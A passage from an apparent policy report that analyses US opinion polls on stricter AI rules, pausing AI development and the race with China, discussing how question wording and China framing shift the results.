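| Change Research, 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China might take the lead, or looser ones | A majority for stricter rules |
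| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | A pause to reduce the risks, or continued development | 48% to 31% for a pause |

The two largest majorities come from questions that made caution seem to have little downside. Fox News did not tell voters that a careful approach might cause the United States to lose its lead. The AI Policy Institute described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which would appeal to people who fear China. On a harder question in the institute's poll, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to impose safety restrictions and stop any country from building very powerful AI, while only 23% wanted to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But voters could choose the restrictions without accepting a Chinese lead, because the restrictions were meant to apply to China too.

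The Change Research question is the best test of the argument because it included the possible downside of stricter rules. Even among Republicans, more people wanted stricter rules than opposed them. Swartz's account gives no percentages, so we cannot tell how large the margin was.

Opinion was more divided in the Politico poll. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary, which says that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity but people were split on whether to "slow down and potentially fall behind". No option won a majority, and 22% did not know. People who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, and Democratic voters by 58% to 28%. Opinion may have been more divided because the question mentioned falling behind, or just because a pause is a stronger measure than a rule.

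Trump's position is not clearly popular with his own voters. In the week he called the danger a hoax, slightly more of them wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, if the figures are right.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026, found that most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These goals are hard to combine, but Amodei's plan aims at both, so voters who want both are closer to him than to Trump or Sanders.

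Voters also see the race differently from officials in Washington. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. American models are several months ahead on most tests. When a pollster asks these people about giving up the lead, some may think there is no lead to give up. Learning that the United States is ahead could make them more willing to slow down, because the country has time to spare, or less willing, because it has a lead to lose.

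Pew Research Center found that 43% of respondents considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view that the country is in an AI race, and that people who know more about AI care more about U.S. leadership.

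### Does mentioning China change minds?

The competition argument persuades some voters. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project linked to the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked voters the same question about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Afterwards, 33% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, apparently up 14 percentage points, but 50% still preferred limits on AI development.

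Asking voters the same question before and after a warning about China probably exaggerates the warning's effect, because they can guess which way the pollster expects them to move. They also heard about the danger from China without a matching account of the danger from AI. A fairer test would randomly divide voters into groups, mention China to only some of them, and ask each person once.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment, run before ChatGPT existed, on Americans' views of military AI spending. Some participants read a nationalist message about the need to stay ahead of China, others read about the risks of an arms race, and others read an appeal to common humanity. The nationalist message and the appeal to common humanity made little difference, but the warning about an arms race reduced by 27% agreement that the United States should invest more in military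 AI. Opinions about safety rules might not change in the same way, particularly now that voters have heard politicians cite competition with China for years.
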